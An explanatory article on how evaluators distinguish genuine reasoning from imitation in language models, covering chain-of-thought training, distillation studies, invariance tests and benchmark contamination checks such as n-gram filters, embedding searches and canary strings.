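# Telling imitation of reasoning apart from actual reasoning in AI evaluations

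## What would count as reasoning, and what as imitation of it?

Developers and outside evaluators use reasoning tests, such as mathematics problems, logic puzzles and planning tasks, to estimate what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do. Most of the systems they test this way are language models, programs that continue a given text. A language model can score well without having the ability the test is meant to measure, for instance because the questions and their answers appeared in the text it learned from. It can also write pages that read like careful thought, whether or not they had much to do with its final answer. Evaluators have several methods for telling such cases from actual reasoning, and all of them depend on a prior idea of how the two differ.

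### Training and the chain of thought

A language model begins as a neural network, a layered program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of AI capabilities and risks, divides the model's development into stages. In pre-training, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its mistakes. For text, the task is to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). In post-training, developers refine the resulting base model, partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs, penalises others and adjusts the weights accordingly. Where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics or coding, the result of the check can determine the reward.

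A chain of thought is the step-by-step text that a model writes before its answer. It started in 2022 as a prompting trick. *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, in Quanta Magazine, recounts how models gave better answers to simple logic and mathematics problems when users showed them written-out examples or told them to think step by step. The steps help partly because every token a model writes becomes input for the next one. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) reviews theoretical work showing that a model forced to answer at once cannot solve many problems that need one step after another. Writing the steps out gives it more computation. A reasoning model is a language model trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought unprompted. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, was the first.

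The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives two models' answers to a riddle about a thing that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until someone grinds it, and sits dry until it drowns. The model without a chain of thought wrongly answered "sugar cube", then gave a tidy line-by-line explanation of why a sugar cube fits. The reasoning model tried a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and correctly settled on the coffee bean, but one of its steps was muddled. The sentence that should dismiss the pencil and the candle calls them a good fit, then gives a reason that counts against them.

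What developers reward in training bears on whether a model's steps are reasoning or an imitation of it. *Position* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025) describes the recipe behind R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model writes intermediate text and an answer, a program checks the answer but not the intermediate text, and training makes sequences that end in correct answers more likely. Other recipes also reward the steps. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* (Kempt and Lavie, 2026) describes training in which people rank solutions for quality and logical coherence, and a second model learns to predict the rankings. This rewards steps that look coherent to a rater, which is close to rewarding sound steps but not the same.

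### What a score leaves open

A benchmark score counts a model's correct answers but doesn't show how the model reached them. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) calls this underdetermination, meaning that systems that work very differently inside can give the same outputs for the same inputs. Part of its remedy is to build a system that nobody would credit with thought and see whether it reaches the same score. Lawrence and Maasch (2025), in *Position*, make the point with "reasoning zombies", systems that behave like reasoners but have no valid reasoning mechanism. A perfect zombie, which would match a reasoner in all circumstances, is only a thought experiment, but they argue that imperfect ones already exist and that experiments can often expose them.

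What such a system imitates may be the answer, the procedure or the text, and an evaluator needs different evidence for each.

An answer can come from memory instead of reasoning. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (Kambhampati, 2024) gives the example of the interview question about why manhole covers are round. The first candidates to hear it had to work out an answer, but today a good answer mostly shows that the candidate has studied a list of interview questions. A language model has been trained on far more of these lists than any candidate has studied.

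A model can use a real procedure that works only on a narrow range of problems. Millière and Rathkopf contrast a network that stores a giant table of sums with one that has learned a general method of addition; the table is useless for any sum that is not in it. Many cases fall between these two. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) compares the model to a student who has seen many worked solutions and can solve a new problem as long as it comes in the same format. In *CoT is Not True Reasoning*, Shao and Cheng (2025) say that a model may add three-digit numbers correctly by reproducing the carrying steps it saw in training. They predict that it would fail in a radically different system of symbols because it could not derive the rules. They report no experiment, and the standard is strange, since nobody can derive the rules of an unknown notation. A fairer test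 would state the new rules and check whether the model can follow them.

Finally, the text a model writes while solving a problem does not settle whether it reasoned. DeepSeek's researchers highlighted moments when R1 wrote "aha" in the middle of a solution. A person who writes this is reporting a sudden change in how they see the problem. Kambhampati and colleagues object that there is no basis for reading a model's output the same way, and suggest that such phrases may be routines picked up from human writing. A model can write fluent steps for an answer it recalled, or muddled steps while following a sound procedure. Researchers have found that they can delete many written steps without changing the answer, which is evidence against treating the text as a record of the work but does not show whether the model had a general procedure.

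### A definition that evaluators can test

Shao and Cheng say that true reasoning requires systematic combination of known concepts, manipulation of abstract symbols, causal understanding, logical consistency, and generalisation to problems with a different structure. Lawrence and Maasch define reasoning as a process of selecting rules and applying them exactly to prior beliefs and current evidence. Most of these criteria concern what happens inside the system, which evaluators often cannot observe.

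Generalisation is the part of reasoning that can be observed in behaviour, and it supports a narrower working definition. A procedure is general if it still works when familiar cues are gone, whereas imitation produces the answer, or the text of reasoning, by a method that fails without them. A cue here is any feature that accompanied a type of problem in training but has no bearing on its solution, such as the usual names, numbers or phrasing. Millière and Rathkopf use much the same criterion when they tie competence to how general and flexible a system's computations are, rather than to how closely they resemble human ones.

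Kambhampati's group applied this idea to Blocks World, a standard planning exercise about restacking toy blocks. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, solved about 30% of the problems. The researchers then disguised the names of the objects and actions but kept the logic the same. GPT-4's score collapsed, while ordinary planning software solved the disguised problems easily. GPT-4 is long obsolete and its score is weak evidence about current models, but the test design is still useful.

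Whether a procedure survives such a change is rarely a yes-or-no matter. Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, offers a way to write this down. Let κ(·|x) stand for the probabilities that a model assigns to each possible next token after the text x, and let t be a change to the text that preserves its logic. The model is approximately invariant under a set of such changes if, for every t in the set,

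V(κ(·|x), κ(·|t(x))) ≤ ε.

V is the total variation distance, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 in the original wording and 0.6 after a change of names that doesn't affect the answer. The distance is then at least 0.3, so ε can't be smaller than that for this model. δ applies to rules of logic. Given "if P then Q" and "P", the model should give "Q" a probability of at least 1 − δ.

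Perfect reasoning would have ε and δ at zero. No language model achieves this, and neither do people, who make more mistakes multiplying twelve-digit numbers than three-digit ones. A model can also have a small ε for changed names and a large one for reordered sentences. "Does it reason?" is therefore a poor question for a test, but an evaluator can report which changes a procedure still worked under and how much accuracy it lost.

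### The positions

Kambhampati argues that language models perform "universal approximate retrieval". Unlike a database, which returns stored records exactly, a language model rebuilds a likely continuation word by word. It can therefore blend fragments into text that appears nowhere in its training data, but it cannot guarantee to repeat anything accurately. In 2024 he saw no compelling reason to believe that the models reason at all. In 2026 he told Quanta Magazine that reasoning models fall somewhere between pattern matching and reasoning, closer to pattern matching, and compared the chain of thought to mumbling to oneself to jog the memory. He does not dispute the models' results, including an OpenAI model's solution in May 2026 of the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics. The theory's weakness is that it can accommodate almost any success if a model may retrieve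 and combine patterns at any level of abstraction. It is more informative when it predicts a failure, as it did with the disguised blocks.

Højer reaches a similar conclusion through statistics. A language model takes in a bounded stretch of text and returns probabilities for the next token, which makes it a Markov kernel. Training fits those probabilities to data and does not enforce logic, so any consistency in the output reflects regularities in the data. Højer would replace "reasoning" with "inference", the statistician's word for generalising from a sample. The description is accurate but excludes less than it seems to, because a program that did flawless long division on inputs of bounded length would also be a Markov kernel, with all its probability on the correct digit. Only measurement can show how close a given model comes to that, and Højer holds that even a good measurement would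 show only the kernel's stability.

Kempt and Lavie argue, by contrast, that if reasoning is the ability to solve problems or produce new information by one's own intellectual capacity, it can be purely behavioural, and a system can acquire it by imitating people who reason well. Children learn much of their reasoning this way. Kempt and Lavie think the "stochastic parrot", a 2021 metaphor for models that recombine language without understanding it, suited earlier systems but now leads people to underestimate the risks of newer ones, which can use their own intermediate text to correct themselves. They concede that this process is brittle, because one wrong step carries through to the result and unsuitable inputs easily derail it. They use "imitation" to describe how a system learned a procedure, whereas the working definition above concerns when the procedure fails, and a procedure learned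 by copying may still be fully general.

Asked how OpenAI's model had solved the unit distance problem, Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at the company, told Quanta Magazine that "the model is reasoning like a human would" and pointed to the chain of thought that OpenAI had released. The released text was a rewritten summary that two human experts had prepared with the help of another OpenAI model. It can show that mathematicians can understand the argument, but it is weak evidence of how the model found it. Bubeck also finds it more productive to ask what the models can do than to explain their successes away, a view that does not depend on his claim about human-like reasoning.

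Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute accepts that reasoning models outperform their predecessors, but worries that they may be right for the wrong reasons. She grants that this can be tolerable, as with AlphaFold, Google's system for predicting protein structures, which works through statistical associations that nobody has spelled out. How a system reaches its results matters less when someone can check each one. Otherwise, the only reason to trust a new answer is that whatever produced the earlier ones will carry over to the new case. Tal Linzen, of New York University and Google, similarly wants a system that applies an algorithm reliably, whether or not anyone calls that reasoning. Evaluators don't need to settle the dispute over the word either.

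### People match patterns too

When a model solves one problem but fails another with the same structure, critics conclude that it was matching patterns. Much of the sceptical case rests on this inference, which assumes that people do not do the same. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026) tests this assumption with 433 prompts, given to 142 people and 46 language models. Each prompt is a short everyday scenario with a blank and two possible fillings. In one, the soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the soup gets warmer or colder. The answer is "colder", because the soup is not on the stove.

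People averaged 71%, where guessing would give 50%. Their accuracy depended on details that should not matter. They were better at working out that Chicago is still north of Ali after Ali turns around than at working out the same thing about a painting. In the soup scenario, 79% answered correctly when it featured coffee, but fewer than 1% did when it featured stew. The models tended to make mistakes in the same places. Inattention does not explain the human errors, because people in a second group tended to repeat theirs when a question was repeated, and would even defend them. Ambiguity may explain some. The study acknowledges that its scenarios are slightly ambiguous, and a reader who hears about stew and a stove may reasonably assume that Ali is heating the stew. But the scenario's content prompts that assumption, so this is still an example of the effect at issue.

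In the models they could inspect internally, Studdiford and Lupyan then identified attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) that responded to the abstract relation, such as north against south, and others that responded to the incidental content, such as painting against mountain. Switching off the content-sensitive heads made the models' answers far less human-like than switching off the abstract ones did. The models also contained abstract representations, but their human-like behaviour depended mostly on the content-sensitive heads.

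This rules out the popular inference that a system does not reason merely because irrelevant content affects its answers, unless we are willing to say the same of most people judging the stew example. It does not make people and models equivalent. The scenarios were everyday ones, and according to the study, people who err on them can also step back and see the mistake, and they rely on diagrams, learned algorithms and paper for formal work. The strongest models also departed from the human pattern. DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 87%, with fewer of the typical human errors, and the researchers could not say whether more abstract mechanisms were responsible. Evaluations therefore need a human baseline on the same altered items, since a model's drop in accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how far people's accuracy drops.

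### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists have long distinguished competence, an underlying capacity, from performance, what a person does on a given occasion. A student may perform well without competence by cheating, or know the material but panic and perform badly. Millière and Rathkopf restate the distinction without presupposing a human mind. They define performance as how closely behaviour meets a standard of success on a task, and competence as the computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions.

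Evaluators can err by crediting a model with an ability it lacks or by denying one it has. Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers readily guard against the first error but seldom against the second. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the second error "anthropodenial", a term borrowed from the primatologist Frans de Waal. It covers dismissing a capacity because it does not take a recognisably human form, and holding models to standards that people would not meet either.

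Ordinary features of a test can make a model seem to lack an ability it has. One such feature is an extra demand unrelated to the ability being tested. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study in which Hu and Frank used two methods to test whether models are sensitive to grammar. They asked the model which of two sentences was better, "every child has studied" or "every child have studied", and they also compared the probabilities it assigned to each. The probabilities often revealed more grammatical knowledge than the explicit answers did. Another such feature is unequal preparation. In one comparison on deeply nested sentences, people had beaten the models, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better. A limit on computation can also hide an ability,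 since the same reasoning model can fail a problem when it may write only a short chain of thought and solve it when it may write a long one.

If competence means capacity under ideal conditions, an advocate can blame any failure on the conditions. Millière and Rathkopf's treatment of the grammar case suggests checking that the suspected obstacle lowers performance and is independent of the ability under test. Too much help can also make a model look more capable than it is. Kambhampati warns of the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's unwitting signals. Someone who knows the solution and keeps prompting a model until it gets there may be steering a series of guesses, in which case that person deserves the credit for the final answer.

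## Can a model learn the look of reasoning without the ability?

Researchers have deliberately produced imitation by training one language model on text that another wrote. They use supervised fine-tuning, which further trains an existing model to reproduce example outputs token by token. When the examples come from a stronger model, this is called distillation, and the stronger model is called the teacher and the weaker one the student. Because the researchers know what the student copied, they can check whether it learned anything besides the style.

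### Copying ChatGPT

In early 2023 several groups fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers, and some reported that their models nearly matched it. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and two sizes of Meta's LLaMA, with 1.5 to 13 billion weights, on up to 150 million tokens, mostly from conversations that ChatGPT's users had shared online. About 70 crowd workers then compared the fine-tuned models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. The workers rated about 70% of the fine-tuned models' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

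On tests with fixed right answers, however, copying brought no improvement in general knowledge, coding or factual questions, and sometimes lowered scores. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions about Wikipedia topics, the largest student scored 20% before the training and 15% after it, while ChatGPT scored 31%. Yet the students' style had come very close to ChatGPT's. When ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA also used one 13% of the time before training and 81% of the time after it. A second answer from ChatGPT itself did so 83% of the time. In one example, a student explained a machine-learning method with an overview, a list and a closing summary, much as ChatGPT had, but got the content completely wrong.

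Imitation could transfer knowledge when the training examples matched the test. Training the same LLaMA model on about 6,000 synthetic question-and-answer pairs in the style of Natural Questions raised its score on that benchmark from 20% to 27%. A broad sample of conversations probably teaches mostly style, because answers about unrelated subjects, such as cooking and algebra, can share a layout and tone but not facts.

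Gudibande and colleagues attribute the crowd workers' verdict to a lack of expertise and time, which led them to judge answers by confidence and structure. GPT-4 followed the same trends when the researchers used it as a grader, so automating the grading did not remove the bias. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), a study of automated graders, isolates the effect of style by having a model rewrite an answer to be very concise, or to use as few different words as possible. The model is instructed to keep the meaning and any factual errors, so that a change in the grade can be attributed to style.

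A chain of thought gives graders even more style to react to, and some of that style is a poor guide to reasoning. Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, used GPT-4o to label the habits in 15,282 answers from 15 small open models. Reasoning models expressed doubt in 25–85% of their answers, compared with 4–28% for comparable ordinary models. Answers that expressed doubt were right less often, by 14 to 16 percentage points. This gap disappeared for the reasoning models when the researchers compared repeated attempts at the same question, so the doubt probably marks hard questions more than bad reasoning. Self-correction was a better sign of a right answer. Across repeated attempts at the same question, a reasoning model was 27 points more accurate when it corrected itself, compared with 8 points for its ordinary counterpart.

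The habit most strongly linked to correct answers was confidence that matched the strength of the argument. That result is harder to trust because GPT-4o could see the correct answer while labelling, which may well have made it more likely to label confidence as justified when the answer was right.

### Copying the chain of thought

The ChatGPT imitators had copied finished answers. After R1 appeared, researchers could also copy a model's reasoning steps, and the results were much better. In *Style over Substance*, Lippmann and Yang (2025) asked how much of the gain came from style. They analysed 17,000 successful reasoning traces and found the same recurring stages: framing the problem, exploring, checking and combining the results. Stock phrases such as "Wait", "What if" and "Let me check" marked the transitions between stages.

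Lippmann and Yang then wrote a prompt that made GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, produce traces with these stages and phrases. They fine-tuned three models on about 18,000 of these traces, and separately on the same number from R1, using only traces that reached the right answer. They made another set by altering the GPT-4o traces to end in wrong answers, and a control set with only the questions and answers. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems.

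| Fine-tuned on | Llama 3.2 (3 billion weights) | Ministral (8 billion) | Qwen2.5 (32 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 36.4 | 52.8 | 76.8 |
| Questions and answers only | 40.6 | 56.2 | 78.8 |
| GPT-4o traces, wrong answers | 48.2 | 62.8 | 80.2 |
| GPT-4o traces, right answers | 64.2 | 77.0 | 83.4 |
| R1 traces, right answers | 68.4 | 78.2 | 89.0 |

Content made a large difference, as the gap between the third and fourth rows shows. Lippmann and Yang explicitly do not claim that style explains the results and content hardly matters, since the traces with wrong answers still contain correct reasoning until near the end. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of the stock phrases, because it includes no students trained on GPT-4o's plain correct solutions. Length is another confound, because the students wrote much longer chains of thought after training, which gave them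 more computation per problem.

One comparison suggests that the training mostly brought out ability the students probably already had. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a harder competition, Qwen2.5 scored 46.7% after learning from GPT-4o's traces, while GPT-4o itself scored 16.7% with the same prompt.

In *The Emperor's New Reasoning*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, on only ten worked solutions. Its average score across five mathematics benchmarks rose from 37.8% to 64.0%. Fine-tuning instead on ten solutions with wrong answers gave 62.6%, and ten containing garbled characters gave 51.6%. Fine-tuning on ten answers with no steps lowered the score to 8.3%.

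Yang and colleagues conclude that most of the gain is format imitation and that evaluations of such models may overestimate their reasoning. But the evidence is at least as consistent with the original evaluation underestimating the model's reasoning. Ten solutions cannot teach a model much mathematics, so a model that scores 64% after seeing them could almost certainly do most of that mathematics before. It would then have scored only 37.8% at first because it did not lay out its work in a way that used its ability. Results from other models support this reading. The same ten examples barely improved a Mistral model that started at 3.7% on a slightly larger set of benchmarks, and did not improve a much larger Qwen model that already scored 59.2%. With more examples, up to 2,500 from each source, scores fluctuated without improving.

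Other studies also found that a trace can be useful without being correct. In *Language Models Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) also distilled long chains of thought. They found that the chains' overall structure matters more than the details of individual steps, according to Snorkel AI's *Research spotlight*. *Shape of Thought* reports gains from traces that all end in wrong answers, sometimes larger than the gains from solutions written by people. The paper suggests that text from another model is easier to learn from because it is closer to what the student model would write anyway. Content still matters, though, as *From Solver Trajectories to Teaching Trajectories* (2026) found that small models generally learned more from traces without failed steps than from traces with them.

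A model can learn style without ability, as the ChatGPT imitators did, but the style can still affect what the model does. A model continues from its own text, so learning to write "let me check" also makes it more likely to check, though how well it checks depends on its other abilities.

Fine-tuning can also hide an ability that a model still has. *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes models that got substantially worse after fine-tuning on another model's outputs. Its tentative explanation is that the training forced them into a style of reasoning they were bad at using. A little training on unrelated material to restore the old style recovered most of the loss, so an evaluator who tested such a model before then would have underestimated its ability.

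### The teacher's language or its way of working?

DeepSeek fine-tuned six smaller Qwen and Llama models on R1's traces, and these distilled models can be used to test what a student model learns from its teacher. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared the length of each model's chain of thought with the time people needed for the same problems, which included arithmetic, syllogisms and everyday causal judgments. The first Chinese phrase in the title refers to a man who tries to copy the way people in Handan walk, fails, and forgets how he used to walk.

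R1 wrote more on problems that took people longer, with a correlation of 0.64. The correlation averaged 0.34 for the student models trained to copy R1 and 0.53 for ordinary instruction-tuned versions of the same models, so the copying seems to have weakened a pattern that was already there. The students were still more accurate than the instruction-tuned versions, averaging 90.0% against 85.7% overall and 96.4% against 83.9% on syllogisms.

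Hu and colleagues describe this as acquiring the teacher's language without its cognitive structure. That fairly describes how the students spread their effort, but it is weaker evidence about whether they can reason. A model that is quick on problems people find slow may solve them differently. R1 is also far larger than its students, so comparing them doesn't separate the effect of training method from that of size. Hu and colleagues add that the students multiply their tokens per correct answer by about 2.44 regardless of difficulty, but they calculate this from averages, which cannot show what happens on individual problems.

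*Beyond Imitation* (2026) proposes a more direct check. The researchers give a student model the beginning of a correct solution written by its teacher, let it continue several times, and record how often it reaches the right answer. A student that has learned only the teacher's phrasing should benefit little from good intermediate steps, whereas one that can use them should succeed more often as it sees more of the solution.

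### Training on data that the researchers control

Nobody outside the companies that build large models knows exactly what the models were trained on, so it is hard to tell when a problem is new to them. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025), Zhao, Tan and colleagues at Arizona State University avoided this difficulty by training small models from scratch, using only data they had created themselves. The data consisted of strings of letters and two rules for changing them. One rule replaces each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, so APPL becomes NCCY. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPL becomes PPLA. A typical problem gave a string and two rules to apply in order, and the model had to write the intermediate string and then the answer.

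The models got 100% right on combinations of rules from their training. The researchers then trained a model on three of the four combinations and tested it on the fourth, moving a letter twice. It wrote the correct intermediate string every time but got only 0.01% of the final answers right. Another model had learned to replace the letters and then move one. When tested on the same rules in reverse order, it wrote the wrong intermediate string every time but got every final answer right, because these two rules give the same result in either order.

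Changes in length and format also hurt performance. Models trained on four-letter strings failed on strings of three or five letters, and tended to add or drop letters to match the familiar length. Models trained only on one-step problems failed on two-step problems, and vice versa. Inserting a meaningless symbol among the letters or rules lowered scores.

Some of these tests are impossible for any reasoner. In one, a model trained on a single rule had to apply the other without any information about what the unfamiliar symbol meant. The untried combination is a fairer test, and the model did fail it, though training on three combinations of two rules does little to teach a model that each rule is a separate part. The model picked up the new combination quickly after fine-tuning on data in which only about 0.015% of the examples came from it. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that the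 model depends on similar patterns in training, but it is also what one would expect if the model had already learned nearly everything it needed.

The study backs its interpretation with a theorem. Leaving out a term that shrinks as the number of training examples grows, it is

R_test ≤ R_train + 2BΔ.

R_train is the average error on the training problems, R_test is the expected error on the test problems, and B is the largest possible error on one problem. Δ is the total variation distance between the two sets of problems, the measure that Højer applied to a model's next-token probabilities. The theorem sets a ceiling on the test error but does not predict that the error will be large. If the test combinations never occurred in training, which is the case that matters here, Δ is 1 and the ceiling is at least 2B. That is twice the largest possible error, so the theorem is compatible with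 any score, including a perfect one.

The pattern held for models from 62,000 to 3 billion weights, and the researchers saw similar trends when they fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B on the letter problems. But fine-tuning on a narrow set of problems mainly tests what that set teaches. The training of a large commercial model covers far more kinds of problem, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot measure how far a given test lies from it. In an early example that supported the study, a Gemini model worked out that 1776 was a leap year and then concluded that it was a normal one. The Decoder's *Yet another study doubts that LLM reasoning shows true logic* reports that GPT-5 Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro both got the question right. The letter experiments establish that a model can write fluent, correct-looking steps with a procedure that fails after one small change from its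 training problems, but they don't measure how often this happens in larger models.

### Copying and reinforcement learning

Supervised fine-tuning rewards a student for matching its teacher's text, whereas R1's reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers, however the model reached them. Hu and colleagues argue that this is why R1 allocates its reasoning effort sensibly and its students don't. They say that copying gives filler the same weight as a crucial step, while reinforcement learning preserves a long chain only if it helped. But a reward for the final answer also reinforces everything in a successful chain, including filler. Over many attempts, filler appears in failures as well as successes, so training doesn't consistently encourage or discourage it.

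Some results fit this account. *Memorize Theorems, Not Instances* (2026) asked fine-tuned models whether Pythagoras's theorem applied to triangles with various angles, and found that the words "right angle" could mislead them when the angle was not 90 degrees. *The Imitation Game* (2026) compared copying with reinforcement learning. Copying raised scores by 5.5 points on a benchmark where learning the answer format helps, but by only 3.3 on MIMIC, the study's main target. Reinforcement learning raised scores by 9.8 points on MIMIC and 8.9 on a programming benchmark. The study credits it with "genuine reasoning strategies", though it measured how widely the gains spread, not how the models reasoned.

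*Select and Improve* (2026) reports controlled experiments on models that had already learned more than one pattern of reasoning. Reinforcement learning brought them to near-perfect accuracy, mainly by teaching them which pattern to use for which problem. The same process may explain the "aha" moments in R1's traces, if earlier training had already supplied the habit and reinforcement learning made it more frequent.

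The training method also doesn't determine what a particular model can do. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) describes a distilled model that outperformed one trained with reinforcement learning directly after pre-training. The distilled model had picked up R1's logical connectives and human-sounding phrases, and the study suggests that this style partly explains its success.

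## Has the model already seen the test?

Zhao and colleagues knew which problems were new to their models because they had made all the training data themselves. For other models, an evaluator has to search the training data, if the developer allows it, or look for traces of the test in the model's behaviour. Neither approach is reliable, partly because the same problem can be worded in many ways.

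### Searching the training data

The simplest check looks for shared sequences of words. A program searches the training data for every run of 13 consecutive words in a test item. If it finds a match, the developer deletes the training text or marks the test item as contaminated. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) calls this 13-gram overlap filtering. OpenAI used this method for GPT-3 in 2020 and searched for shared strings of 50 characters for GPT-4.

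Changing one word in every 13 defeats a filter that looks for 13-word matches between training data and test items. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) got test items past such filters by paraphrasing or translating them. A model with 13 billion weights that trained on these variants could match GPT-4's benchmark scores. They also found that 8–18% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, overlapped with public training sets. Text generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 contained test items too, so a developer who trains on such text can contaminate a model without copying from any test.

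An embedding search looks for similar content instead of shared words. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar content tend to get similar lists. The usual measure of similarity treats two lists, u and v, as arrows in space and takes the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|).

The cosine similarity of two questions is 1 when the arrows representing them point the same way and 0 when the arrows are at right angles. Two quite different questions about triangles may score high, so a person or another model still has to read the closest matches.

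Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched Olmo 3's published training data for semantic duplicates of test items. A semantic duplicate is worded differently from the test item but shares its logical core, so learning to solve the duplicate is enough to solve the test item. The researchers embedded all of the post-training data and a random 1% of the pre-training data, about 260 gigabytes of text. Gemini 3 Flash then judged up to 100 texts per dataset from the 0.1% most similar to each test item, and Gemini 3 Pro rechecked the pairs Flash flagged. The researchers also labelled 190 pairs by hand. Flash accepted as duplicates at most 5.5% of the pairs the researchers considered non-duplicates, but missed up to 30% of those in which one problem contained the other.

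The search found duplicates for 76% of the test problems from CodeForces, a programming-contest site, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. One MBPP exercise is to write a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data contained a function that does this by a different method. Any Python course might cover that task, so the 100% figure is probably due more to how elementary MBPP is than to leaks. The CodeForces figure is more surprising, although easier problems there were also more likely to have duplicates.

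Spiesberger and colleagues then ran published filters on the duplicate pairs. The best one, GPT-4's 50-character check, removed 6.5% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.3% of the MBPP pairs. All the filters together removed 10.9% and 0.6%, respectively. Most of the filters are meant to catch copies, and one that removed every text sharing an algorithm with a test problem would also remove much of what a model needs to learn programming. But exact copies also got through. Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data contained word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of the test items in ZebraLogic, a set of logic-grid puzzles, though the Olmo team has since corrected this.

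### What near-copies do to a score

To measure the effect of duplicates, Spiesberger and colleagues split each benchmark in half, fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half, and tested it on the original items of both halves. They also tested it on a control benchmark from a similar field to see whether any improvement carried over. MuSR asks for deductions from long stories such as murder mysteries, and it has no natural duplicates in the data they searched. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with ranges where the researchers tried several ways of writing the duplicates.

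| Benchmark (control) | Fine-tuned on | Seen half | Unseen half | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (TrueDetective) | Nothing further | – | 66 | 28 |
| | Exact copies | 88 | 87 | 28 |
| | Semantic duplicates | 86–88 | 86–88 | 28–30 |
| ZebraLogic (ARC-Challenge) | Nothing further | – | 37 | 50 |
| | Exact copies | 48 | 43 | 50 |
| | Semantic duplicates | 28–39 | 28–37 | 49–51 |
| MBPP (HumanEval) | Nothing further | – | 46 | 55 |
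| | Exact copies | 63 | 49 | 49 |
| | Semantic duplicates | 55 | 54 | 67 |

The model improved by about 20 points on MuSR stories it had never trained on, as much as on the ones it had, so memorised answers can't explain the gain. Its score on the control did not change, and fine-tuning on texts that were only close to MuSR in the embedding search had almost no effect. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalization, meaning a gain that extends to a benchmark's unseen items but not to related benchmarks.

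The other two benchmarks fit the description less well. Semantic duplicates of ZebraLogic barely improved the model's score on it and sometimes lowered it. Semantic duplicates of MBPP also raised the HumanEval score by 12 points, which looks like ordinary learning. Even the MuSR result rests on a weak control. Olmo 3 was close to guessing on TrueDetective (28% against about 24%), so that test may not detect a modest improvement.

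The researchers also tested a more realistic rate of duplication. They estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given MBPP problem, and applied that rate to MuSR. They fine-tuned three models on 10,000 examples, 500 of which were semantic duplicates (four for each of 125 MuSR items). After ten passes through the data, the models scored 10 to 11 points higher on unseen MuSR items than models trained without the duplicates. For Olmo 3, part of the gap came from the model trained without duplicates getting worse. The rate was realistic only for each individual item. Every item in the seen half had duplicates, so MuSR puzzles made up 5% of the training set.

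A model that improves on new MuSR stories has learned some procedure, but that procedure may depend on cues found only in MuSR. The model's score would then overstate how well it reasons elsewhere, even though it had never seen the test items before.

### Looking for traces in the model

Evaluators who can't search the training data have to test the model itself. Benchmark creators can make this easier by planting a canary string, a unique sequence of characters, in every file. Developers can then delete any document that contains the string, and an auditor can check whether the finished model can produce it. BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks from 2022, popularized the practice. The LessWrong post *reasons to care about canary strings* reports that GPT-4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro have all reproduced the BIG-bench string.

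A model that produces the canary string has trained on some document that contained it, but people also put the string in blog posts about evaluations, so that document may not have been the test. A model that can't produce the string may still have seen the questions in a copy without it. Google removes text containing benchmark questions from Gemini's training data, but doesn't filter for canaries. A commenter on the post with direct knowledge of Gemini defends this as the stronger filter, because it also catches copies without the string, but would prefer to use both. Neither filter restrains a developer who wants a higher score. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) notes that canaries work only if developers look for them and act on them.

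Another check is to give the model the beginning of a test question and see whether it can supply the rest. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did this with MATH-500, the set of competition problems that Lippmann and Yang also used. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems exactly, while Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size, completed 3.8%. On a set of problems newer than either model, neither completed any.

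The comparison with a newer test matters because some questions have predictable endings. When Wu and colleagues gave Llama the first 80% of each problem, it completed 10% of the AIME 2025 problems exactly, although that competition took place after the model's release.

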